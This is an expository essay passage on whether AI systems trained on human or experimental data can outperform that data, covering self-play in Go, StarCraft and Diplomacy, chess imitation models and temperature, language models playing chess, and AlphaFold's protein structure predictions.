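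Although it was trained on no human games, the self-play network was also better at predicting who had won the professional games, with an error of 0.177 against the imitator's 0.207. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its table of results is clear.) The comparison isn't quite fair, because Silver and colleagues gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training the imitator, to stop it from memorising them.

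As in Tesauro's experiment, the self-play network also had far more data. It generated 4.9 million games in three days, about thirty times as many as the KGS collection held in 2016. This difference may not matter in practice, since nobody could have collected 4.9 million expert games in three days.

AlphaGo Master complicates the idea that human data limit a program's ability. It used the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind first trained it on human games and kept the hand-made inputs and playouts of the earlier versions. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, later beat Master 89–11. The program without human data was stronger, but Master was already far better than every human player, so any ceiling set by its starting data was well above human level.

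### Why the loop produces better data than it starts with

AlphaGo Zero improved by studying games between two copies of itself because the search and the rules of Go added information that its network did not already have. Training the network only to reproduce its own first choices would have changed nothing, because it already made those choices.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.60 and move B a probability of 0.10. The search then runs 1,600 simulations. Most early simulations follow A, but the positions after A keep looking bad, while those after B look good. The search ends up trying A 400 times and B 1,000 times. Training then uses these shares, 0.25 and 0.625, as the correct probabilities for that position. In similar positions, the network will now favor B from the start, and the search can spend its simulations on what comes after B.

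AlphaGo Zero's network gives both the move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The first term pulls the estimate towards what really happened. The second pulls the network's first choices towards the choices it makes after looking ahead. In a sense this is still imitation learning, but the demonstrator is the network with search, and it gets stronger whenever its pupil does.

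Training on the result z corrects the network's misjudgments. A network that overrated some kind of position would steer its search towards it, lose games there, and then learn to rate it lower. DeepMind also had each new network play a 400-game match against the current best one, and used the new network to generate games only if it won more than 55 percent.

Tesauro had thought that a game without dice would need some other source of randomness, and AlphaGo Zero used two. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose moves with probability proportional to the number of simulations each had received, so that games did not all begin alike. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move.

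AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go knowledge. It found the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It sometimes learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, simple chases that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### StarCraft: human games as a way to start

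DeepMind soon applied self-play to chess and to the computer game StarCraft II, where leaving out human data worked much less well. StarCraft players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. At any moment a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions. A program that starts with random moves will hardly ever build a sensible army by chance, and neither will the copy it plays against, so both get few useful wins to learn from.

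In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, in *Nature*. They first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which put it above 84 percent of ranked players. It then played against a league of other versions of itself, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The final program ranked above 99.8 percent of players, which is grandmaster level in StarCraft's ranking system but doesn't mean it could regularly beat the best professionals.

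AlphaStar used human games throughout its training. It was penalized for drifting far from the imitator's choices and earned extra reward for following human players' opening plans. When Vinyals and colleagues left out the human data, the program was far weaker. As in Go, the program exceeded the demonstrator limit, but this time it needed human games to do so.

Complicated video games do not always require such records. In 2019 OpenAI's program for Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions after learning from self-play without human replays. However, its programmers rewarded it for reaching intermediate goals, so it still had human guidance about what to aim for.

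### Diplomacy: when the other players are people

Theory supports self-play in games like Go, where the two players have exactly opposed interests. In such games, there is a strategy that achieves at least the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A program that finds this strategy, or comes close, does not need to know anything about people.

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two players, or when players can gain by cooperating. For example, driving works well if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but a driver who has practised only with copies of himself has an even chance of having learned the wrong side.

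Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances to control Europe, has the same problem. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a program without human data to play a version in which players cannot talk. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game it developed its own conventions and did badly when the other players were programs that had learned from human games. Those programs were stand-ins for people, so the evidence is indirect, but it led Bakhtin and colleagues to suggest that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy.

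Their next program, Diplodocus, went back to human games. It chose its strategy to maximize

expected score − λ × (distance from a model of human play)

where λ sets the price of behaving unlike a person. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is imitation. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Again the human records did not hold the program to a human level. They told it something that no amount of self-play could, namely what the other people at the table were likely to do.

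### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Before the Lee match, David Silver of DeepMind told Nature that humans have tricks "that we're not able to train against". Lee found one in the fourth game, when his unexpected 78th move led AlphaGo to misjudge the position and lose. By 2022 Go programs had improved enough that such weaknesses seemed to be gone.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns by a refined version of AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

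People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs it had not been trained against.

This looks like the coverage limit. Two strong copies of KataGo rarely build such rings, so self-play had provided few examples of them. If the shortage of examples were the whole problem, adding more should fix it. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions of this kind to its training. The second was repeated rounds in which a new attacker searched for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The third was a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the problem came from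 the usual type, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

The first two defences worked against the attacks they were designed for, but none of the three held against newly trained attackers, which won 91, 81 and 78 percent of their games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs seem to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is safe, which a human amateur can apply by counting. Adding training examples helped only with similar cases. The third defence used a different network and the weakness remained, so it may have more to do with learning from self-play than with any one design, although the researchers tested only one alternative.

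## Chess: learning only from the games of weaker players

The backgammon and Go programs that surpassed the best human players used self-play, search or both, while the programs that only copied people stayed weaker than the people they copied. These results don't settle whether a program that only imitates people must always be weaker. Chess allows a cleaner test because the website Lichess publishes its users' games with the players' ratings, including about a billion games from the first ten months of 2023. A researcher can discard every game that involved a strong player, train a program on the rest, and see whether it outplays everyone it learned from.

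Zhang and colleagues trained three neural networks, each with 50 million parameters. One learned from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks were trained to predict the next character. They never received the rules, a view of the board, the players' ratings or any reward for winning, and they did not search ahead through possible moves. To make a move, a network continued the text of the game so far. The training text gave each game's result only at the end, so a network had no result to go by when choosing a move.

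Zhang and colleagues rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, a chess program that at full strength is far better than any human. A network that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game. The three Stockfish levels had ratings of about 1,552, 1,842 and 2,142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points, based on several hundred games on Lichess against bots that imitate human players. The ratings used Glicko-2, the system Lichess uses, which works much like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

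The network trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The third network did not surpass the players it was trained on. Under the Elo formula, the first network's 450-point lead gives it an expected score of about 93 percent against a player rated 1,000. The second network's 200-point lead is also much larger than the margins of error. Both gains depended on a setting that made the networks play their most probable move almost every time. When the networks chose moves in the same proportions as the players they were trained on, they did not outplay those players.

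A bigger uncertainty comes from comparing a rating earned against programs with ratings people earned mostly against each other. One of the chess networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) had a Lichess rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against bots. If the same bias applied to Zhang's networks, the real gain would be larger than reported. The bias could be quite different among weak players, though, and Zhang and colleagues did not test their networks against people.

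### How a copy becomes a vote

By the averaging theorem, an exact copy of a mixture of players cannot beat the best of them. To do better, a program has to depart from the proportions it learned. The usual way is a setting called *temperature*. If the network gives move m the probability p(m), then at temperature t the program plays m with probability

p(m)^(1/t) / Σ p(k)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all the possible moves k. At t = 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the moves that were already likely, and as t approaches zero the program always plays the likeliest one.

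Suppose 40 percent of players find the good move in some position and 10 percent choose each of six bad moves. At t = 0.5 the formula squares these numbers, which gives 0.16 for the good move and 0.01 for each bad one. The total is 0.22, so the program plays the good move 73 percent of the time. At t = 0.25 it does so 98 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues used values of t as low as 0.001. In effect the players hold a vote, and the good move wins even though most of them missed it. Even a player who finds such moves 60 percent of the time, much more often than the rest of the group, would still play worse than the vote.

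Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best player in its training data if and only if always choosing the model's most likely move would. They also prove that this happens in two idealized cases. In the first, the data come from a single player who sometimes finds the best move and otherwise moves at random. Even if this player moves at random nine times out of ten, the best of 30 legal moves is played 13 percent of the time and each of the others 3 percent, so the most likely move is always the best one. In the second, each player is perfect in one part of the game and random elsewhere. A model trained on the games of one player who understands only openings and another who understands only endgames then plays both well.

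Real players often make the same mistake because the wrong move is tempting. Suppose that 60 percent of players grab a pawn and lose a piece for it, while 40 percent leave the pawn alone. At a temperature of 0.5, the program grabs the pawn 69 percent of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Wherever the most popular move is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the program play worse than the players it learned from. Whether it outplays them over a whole game depends on how often that happens and how much those positions matter.

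Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the network trained on the weakest players had played at t = 0.001 against the lowest Stockfish level. For each move they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at t = 1, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent, which still doesn't make the program a strong player. The improvement fits the way weak players lose. They play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and if they don't all blunder in the same way, choosing the most likely move removes many of the blunders.

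After about the fifteenth move, almost every position in the records is unique, so it usually has only one player's vote. The network therefore has to pool moves from positions that it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues examined its internal representation and found that positions with similar winning chances tended to lie close together, which suggests that the network groups positions by similarities that matter in chess.

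### Why the third network did not pass its players

Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its players disagreed less. A player rated 1,000 may be roughly a 1,500 player with random mistakes added, but a 1,500 player is not a 2,000 player with random mistakes added. To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. If a fraction p(m) of players chose move m, and the position had n legal moves, the measure was

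−Σ p(m) log p(m) / log n

This measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. Its average fell as the rating limit rose, which they had predicted. But positions that recur so often come mostly from openings, and weak players probably make most of their decisive mistakes later, so this is only modest support.

Another possible explanation is the networks' size. All three were the same size, and none got much above 1,500. That may be about as well as a network of this size can play from text alone, regardless of whose games it learns from. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

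The disagreement account fits the earlier cases. Tesauro's backgammon imitators learned from a single expert, so there were no other players' moves to offset that expert's mistakes. AlphaGo's human-trained network learned from many players, but they were strong amateurs, who presumably share more of their mistakes than beginners do.

### Other ways past the demonstrator

Voting is only one of the ways in which an imitator might outperform the people it copies. Cunningham derives five:

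- *Noise.* People give different answers to the same question, and averaging cancels some of the error. This is the mechanism in the chess experiment.
- *Specialization.* People tend to write about what they know. A program that predicts the typical answer will therefore discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist. It will also discuss astrology like an astrologer.
- *Interpolation.* A program can combine the answers of people with different experience and so answer a question that falls between them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could answer questions in Catalan although only 0.02 percent of its training text was in Catalan. It could probably answer some that no Catalan speaker knew the answer to.
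- *Priors.* A program brings different assumptions to the same data, and they may suit the data better. Research going back to the 1950s found that simple linear formulas made better clinical judgements than experts when there were only a few cues to weigh.
- *Tacit knowledge.* People can judge many things that they cannot explain or produce. A program that predicts those judgements accurately can look for whatever would receive the best one. Cunningham suggests that image generators work somewhat like this, since they are built on programs that learned to match pictures with captions.

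In his 2023 essay, Cunningham called the evidence unclear and reported few clear examples of superhuman performance. The chess experiment, published the next year, provided an example in which a model outperformed people by filtering out the noise in their play, though it was superhuman only in comparison with the weak players in its training data.

Abreu and colleagues later used their web of invented facts to test something close to the first three mechanisms, which they call *denoising*, *selection* and *generalization*. Denoising is the vote, and it behaved as it had in chess. The model far outscored its 100 simulated experts only at low temperature, and stayed close to their level at a temperature of 1.

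Selection can work even without a low temperature, because it breaks the averaging theorem's other assumption, that all the experts face the same mix of questions. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 10 percent of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On a test that is half law and half medicine, each scores 50 percent. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the legal text and the doctor 80 percent of the medical text, a model that copies their combined text exactly gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the legal questions right, and the same share of the medical ones. If each had written half of the text on both subjects, the model would have scored 50 percent. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, such a model can beat both only if the expert who writes more on a question tends to be the one who answers it better.

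In their experiment on selection, the facts fell into 5,000 topics, and each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of all the facts. An expert who was right about a share s of a topic wrote down each fact on it with probability αs + (1 − α). On topics they knew nothing about, experts wrote nothing at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 they wrote down one fact in five, all of them wrong. With enough experts and α close to 1, the trained model answered nearly every question correctly, and it did worse as α fell. Real text plausibly benefits from the same kind of selection, as long as the people who write most about a subject are the ones who understand it. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories as a case where this may not be true.

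Generalization was much harder because the model had to join two facts that no single expert knew together, like the composer's birthplace and its river. It got 34 percent of such questions right, while guessing from which names often occur together got 20 percent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined facts in the training data, but the data already contained all 80,000 that individual experts could supply. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent. The score passed 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate step first, because each step then required only something that an expert had known.

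So the claim that a model cannot combine known facts in ways its training data doesn't cover is too strong, but this model was far from doing so reliably. All three mechanisms also need variety in the data, whether in people's mistakes, their expertise or the combinations they write about. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the mechanisms explains how a model could discover a skill that nobody in the data has. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues say that their chess networks removed errors but showed no sign of ideas that a human expert could not have had.

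### How large the gain was

The demonstrator limit failed in its strict form. Two networks outplayed everyone whose games they had learned from by choosing the most probable human move, which is still imitation. But the gain was 450 rating points in one case, 200 in another and nothing in the third, and the best network, at about 1,500, still played at an ordinary amateur level. Zhang and colleagues cite no dated forecast that such gains would be impossible, so the verdict applies to the general claim.

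AlphaZero learned chess without human games. It is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that uses the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random moves, knew only the rules, and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero then won 28 games and drew 72.

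The match conditions were poor for Stockfish, as Tord Romstad, one of its developers, complained. It had to spend exactly a minute on every move, had little memory, and was a year-old version. DeepMind later ran a longer match under fairer conditions, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports 155 wins and six losses in 1,000 games. The other 839 were draws, so AlphaZero scored 57 percent, a lead of only about 50 Elo points. But Stockfish was already far stronger than any person. At the time it relied on search and on a scoring formula that people had written and tuned, much as Deep Blue had when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Programs that combined human knowledge with search had surpassed the human champion long before any chess program did so through self-play.

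AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings during training. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of its games, noticed that it would sacrifice pieces early for long-term advantages. A vote among club players would also produce the popular openings, but it could hardly produce such sacrifices unless many of the players were already making them.

Ruoss and colleagues kept the human games but replaced the teacher. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best one, without looking further ahead. Their tournament put several kinds of program on one scale:

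| Program | Learned from | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (9 million numbers) | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2,025 |
| Large network (270 million) | Stockfish's estimates | No | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | Self-play | No | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, position values only | Self-play | No | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Yes | 2,470 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for teaching | An earlier Stockfish | Yes | 2,711 |

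The large network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, with some help from Stockfish. The network did not distinguish quick wins from slow ones in completely won positions, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among its top moves there.

The small network was less than a fifth the size of Zhang's networks, yet its rating against bots was 2,054, some 500 points above theirs. The scales are only roughly comparable, and the small network had the advantage of being given the board position and choosing only among legal moves. The main difference, though, is probably that it learned from a superhuman program's evaluations of every legal move, while Zhang's networks learned from the moves people played. Both projects took their positions from ordinary people's games.

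Even so, the large network finished 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, giving it an expected score of less than 10 percent against the engine. Ruoss and colleagues wrote that their method was "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning Stockfish. This is a demonstrator limit set by an engine, and their networks stayed well below it. With a single consistent teacher, there is much less random disagreement for a vote to remove.

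In the table, AlphaZero's move probabilities alone had a rating of 1,777, and search during play added almost 700 points. The rating without search is only a few hundred points above that of the best of Zhang's imitators, if the rating scales are close.

### General language models at the chessboard

General language models have chess games in their training text, and until recently they played badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3, was better than the average Chess.com user, who has a rating of about 611. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which learned mainly by predicting text, also exceeded that average in Ruoss's tests, with a rating of 1,755 against Lichess bots.

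Models have improved rapidly in 2026. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against engines of known strength. On the Lichess scale, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071. The median grandmaster is rated 2,730 on that scale, and the median FIDE Master, a lower title, is rated 2,470. These models were therefore stronger than most amateurs but weaker than a typical titled player.

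Newer models now rank above both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol at games in general. In November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 39 models a combined rating for ten games, including chess. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 356 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 313, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 228 and GPT-5.6 Sol 222. These ratings compare the models with each other, not with people, and don't show how much better the newer models are at chess alone.

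The ranking comes from Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and its data-science site Kaggle. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model receives the current position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and loses if it proposes an illegal move four times in a row. In the early-2026 games, the models were about level in the opening, but the weaker ones fell behind in the middle game and began to attempt more illegal moves. This looks like a coverage limit, because openings recur in the training text and later positions rarely do.

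These results are poor evidence about the demonstrator limit. The training text presumably includes grandmasters' games as well as beginners', so a rating of 2,200 is far below those of the best players in the data. The newer models also do more than imitate, since they reason at length before moving and have usually been trained with reinforcement learning.

Dedicated engines remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, from the main computer-chess rating list for April 2026. That list uses its own scale, so its ratings are not directly comparable with those on Lichess.

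Bhaskar and colleagues also built a language model of their own, QUEEN, that plays much better than the general ones. They connected a small language model to Leela's neural network and first trained it to copy 15,000 explanations of chess positions written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At that stage it had a rating of 1,782, below Sol's own 2,071. They then repeated a cycle much like AlphaGo Zero's, but in words:

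1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the positions that follow from each of them.
3. A second language model merges these explanations into a better account of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the old and new lines of play at the point where they first differ, and the program discards the new account if its move is worse.
5. The model trains on the accounts that remain.

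After seven rounds QUEEN reached a rating of 2,697, about 600 points above the model whose explanations it had started from. It also improved without those explanations. When Bhaskar and colleagues started instead from simple sentences generated from Stockfish's old hand-written scoring rules, the rating rose from 2,115 for the first version to 2,497 three rounds later. Both runs used Leela's network and Stockfish's checks, and QUEEN is still weaker than the Leela network inside it.

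## Protein structure: learning from a fixed archive of experiments

Biologists have trained programs on records of what they measured, whereas a file of chess games records what people decided, including their mistakes. Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds, and most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the *sequence*, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape can take months or years. The task is to predict the positions of the protein's atoms from its sequence.

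Since 1971, researchers have added the protein structures they determine to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held 238,089 protein structures in June 2025, according to *Reformulation of the protein databank for real-time search of geometrical attributes*. The archive is less varied than its size suggests because many entries show the same protein. *Enzyme function and evolution through the lens of bioinformatics* counted only 62,433 distinct sequences among about 202,000 structures in 2023, a tiny fraction of the billions of sequences biologists know. It also found that more than two-thirds of the structures were enzymes.

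The demonstrator limit does not apply here because no person chose these shapes, but two other limits are possible. A program might be no more accurate than the experiments it learned from. It might also have a coverage limit, failing on any *fold* (the overall arrangement of the chain) missing from the archive.

### What biologists expected of the archive

In January 2005, Zhang and Skolnick argued in *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB* that the archive was already large enough to predict the structures of small, simple proteins. The share of new entries with a previously unknown fold had dropped from 27 percent in 1995 to 5 percent in 2001. They took 1,489 proteins, hid the close relatives of each, and searched the rest of the archive for the most similar shape. On average, the best match lay within 2.5 ångströms (Å) of the true structure over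 82 percent of the chain. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Models built from such matches were off by an average of 2.25 Å over the full chain.

Zhang and Skolnick acknowledged that they had found the matches by comparing shapes, which required knowing each protein's structure in advance. They had shown that the archive contained the right pieces, but someone still had to write a program that could pick them out from the sequence alone.

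New folds were getting scarce even for people who looked for them, so laboratories' habit of studying familiar proteins did not fully explain the shortage. In 2000 Steven Brenner and Michael Levitt suggested that laboratories could raise the share of new folds and protein superfamilies to about 40 percent by avoiding relatives of known structures. *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty* reports that by 2006 the centres set up to look for new structures had reached only 16 percent, compared with 4 percent elsewhere.

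Accuracy was the harder problem. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues were optimistic in *The protein folding problem* (2007), writing that researchers had already solved the central problems of principle. But they put the usual error at 2 to 6 Å for proteins of fewer than about 90 amino acids, and listed routinely getting it below 3 Å as a remaining challenge.

Every two years a blind test called CASP measures progress in predicting protein structures. Its organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined but not yet published, and research groups submit predictions. DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018 with a program called AlphaFold and won. That December, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had also entered, wrote that programs might get the overall shape right in most cases within four years if the trend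 continued. He saw no real reason to expect it to continue without new ideas, and he warned that new structures were "not appearing at an increasing rate", so waiting for more data would not help. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, written by that round's assessors, reported that the archive had doubled every three to four years around 2000 but by then took about seven years to double.

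### How AlphaFold 2 got more from the same structures

DeepMind completely redesigned AlphaFold for the 2020 round. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the experimental structures used to train AlphaFold 2 all dated from 30 April 2018 or earlier, a cutoff seven months before AlQuraishi's warning. Its gains over its rivals therefore did not come from later growth in the archive.

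Much of the extra information came from sequences. For each protein, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. Suppose position 12 carries a positive charge and position 87 a negative one in some relatives, and the charges are reversed in others. Then a mutation at one position has apparently favoured a matching mutation at the other, which suggests that the two positions touch in the folded protein even though they are far apart along the chain. Earlier programs reduced the table to a statistic for each pair of positions, while AlphaFold 2 works on the table itself. Its training also included predicting hidden entries in the table, from which it learned how positions vary together.

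This evidence is plentiful. One of the databases covered 2.2 billion sequences. AlphaFold 2 depends on this evidence, and its accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 relatives in the table. Beyond about 100, more relatives added little.

The network also has built-in geometry. It keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions and updates each entry using pairs that form a triangle with it. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart, so information about two pairs constrains the third. The final part of the network shifts and turns each amino acid as a rigid piece, and its calculations work the same way however the whole protein is oriented. Without that property, a network would have to learn from examples that a rotated protein is the same protein. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in geometry with helping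 the network learn far more efficiently from limited data.

Finally, DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on its own predictions. It trained a first version on the archive and used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 percent of the examples from the confident predictions and 25 percent from experiments.

This can make the new network more accurate than the old one because the new one was given less information. The old network had the full table of relatives for each protein, while the new one had to reach the same answer from a sample of the table and often from only part of the chain. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned from its own search, but the rules of Go determined who had won. Nothing outside AlphaFold checked its predictions, so DeepMind relied on the network's own estimate of its accuracy, which matched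 its true accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.76 on structures released later). Jumper and colleagues write that the retraining improved accuracy considerably, though the network was already very accurate without it.

### The blind test of 2020

CASP's main score is called GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and count how many amino acids are close to their true position, using one reference atom for each:

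GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage within 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A prediction with 70 percent within 1 Å, 90 percent within 2 Å, 96 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 89. By AlQuraishi's rule of thumb, random predictions score about 20, a roughly correct overall shape about 50, and a prediction with the details right more than 90.

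AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. DeepMind reported a median of 87 on the hardest category, proteins with no useful match in the archive. The median backbone error, excluding the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. Jumper and colleagues used the same measure on 3,144 chains released after the training cutoff, none with a close match in the training set, and found a median of 1.46 Å.

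AlQuraishi admitted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that his forecast had been wrong. He wrote that in 2018 he had privately expected this level of detail only towards the end of the 2020s, and might have thought it impossible without simulating the physics. Because he recorded this only afterwards, it doesn't count as a dated prediction, but it shows what a well-informed researcher thought possible. He had been right not to expect help from more structures, but they turned out to be unnecessary.

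For single chains with enough known relatives, the claim that unfamiliar folds would defeat a program trained on the archive failed. *Critical assessment of methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a 2019 paper by CASP's organisers, had made a weaker claim with the same condition. It says that the 2018 programs had essentially solved the prediction of overall shape, provided that researchers knew enough sequences from the protein's family.

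### Predictions against the raw measurements

Checking whether a prediction is more accurate than the experimental structure it is scored against requires the raw experimental data. X-ray crystallography, the most common method, produces a map of how densely electrons fill each part of the crystal, and a researcher then fits a model of the protein into the map. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions with 102 such maps, which they had prepared without using the models deposited in the archive. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models.

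That comparison favours the deposited models, because researchers had fitted them to data from the same crystals. A protein can also take a slightly different shape in another crystal. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared structures of the same protein from different crystal forms, and found a median difference of 0.6 Å. The predictions differed from experiment by a median of 1.0 Å, so a good crystal structure was still a better guide than a prediction. Even some parts that AlphaFold had predicted with very high confidence did not fit the maps.

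Structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution, are often less precise. *Modelling peptide–protein complexes* reports that machine-learning predictions sometimes fit the NMR data better than models built from those data by standard NMR methods. This may be because the errors in individual archive entries are mostly unrelated, so a network trained on many thousands of entries would average them out, as the chess networks averaged out players' blunders. Experimental error therefore does not strictly limit a model's accuracy, but AlphaFold 2 had not surpassed the best experiments.

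### Training on fewer structures, or fewer kinds

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 132,000 different protein chains. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, wanted to know how many it needed. DeepMind had not released its training code, so they built a copy they could train themselves and confirmed that it matched the original.

They scored it with lDDT, which measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between neighbouring atoms, where 1 is perfect. Trained briefly on the full set, the copy peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 randomly chosen chains, less than 8 percent of the data, it exceeded 0.81. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, about the same as the first AlphaFold's 0.62 at CASP in 2018, although the test proteins were different. The first AlphaFold had trained on more than 100,000 chains.

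A random sample still contains a bit of everything, so this experiment tests the supply limit more than the coverage limit. For the coverage limit, Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole categories of shape. They used a standard classification that sorts proteins by *class* (mostly spiral segments called helices, mostly flat ones called sheets, or a mixture), then by *architecture* (how these segments lie in space), and then by *topology* (how the chain connects them). They set some topologies or architectures aside for testing and trained new networks on shrinking shares of the rest. The table gives each network's average lDDT on the same general set of recent structures:

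| Share of the remaining categories used in training | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| Half | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10 percent | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5 percent | 0.567 | 0.586 |

A network trained almost entirely on helices scored 0.689 on this set, and one trained almost entirely on sheets scored 0.713. Both scored above 0.7 on proteins that mix the two. When the helix network predicted a protein made mostly of sheets, it got the outline roughly right but placed the atoms too imprecisely to form proper sheets. It also added a small helix that didn't belong.

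Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. A network trained on a tenth of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. Even so, performance fell gradually as variety decreased. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the network mostly learns local patterns, which recur in many different folds, so a new fold may contain few new parts.

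These experiments restricted the structures but not the sequences. Every network still had the tables of related proteins, and some earlier programs had predicted rough structures from such tables without training on any known structures. The results therefore show that a second source of evidence can make up for gaps in the archive, but not that a network would perform equally well without one.

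The full AlphaFold 2 has also predicted shapes that the archive lacks. According to *Investigating the ability of deep learning-based structure prediction to extrapolate*, Bordin and colleagues examined more than 365,000 of its confident predictions and found 25 superfamilies that did not fit the existing classification. This small number is consistent with Zhang and Skolnick's argument, though the program may also be less confident about unusual shapes, which would exclude them from the count.

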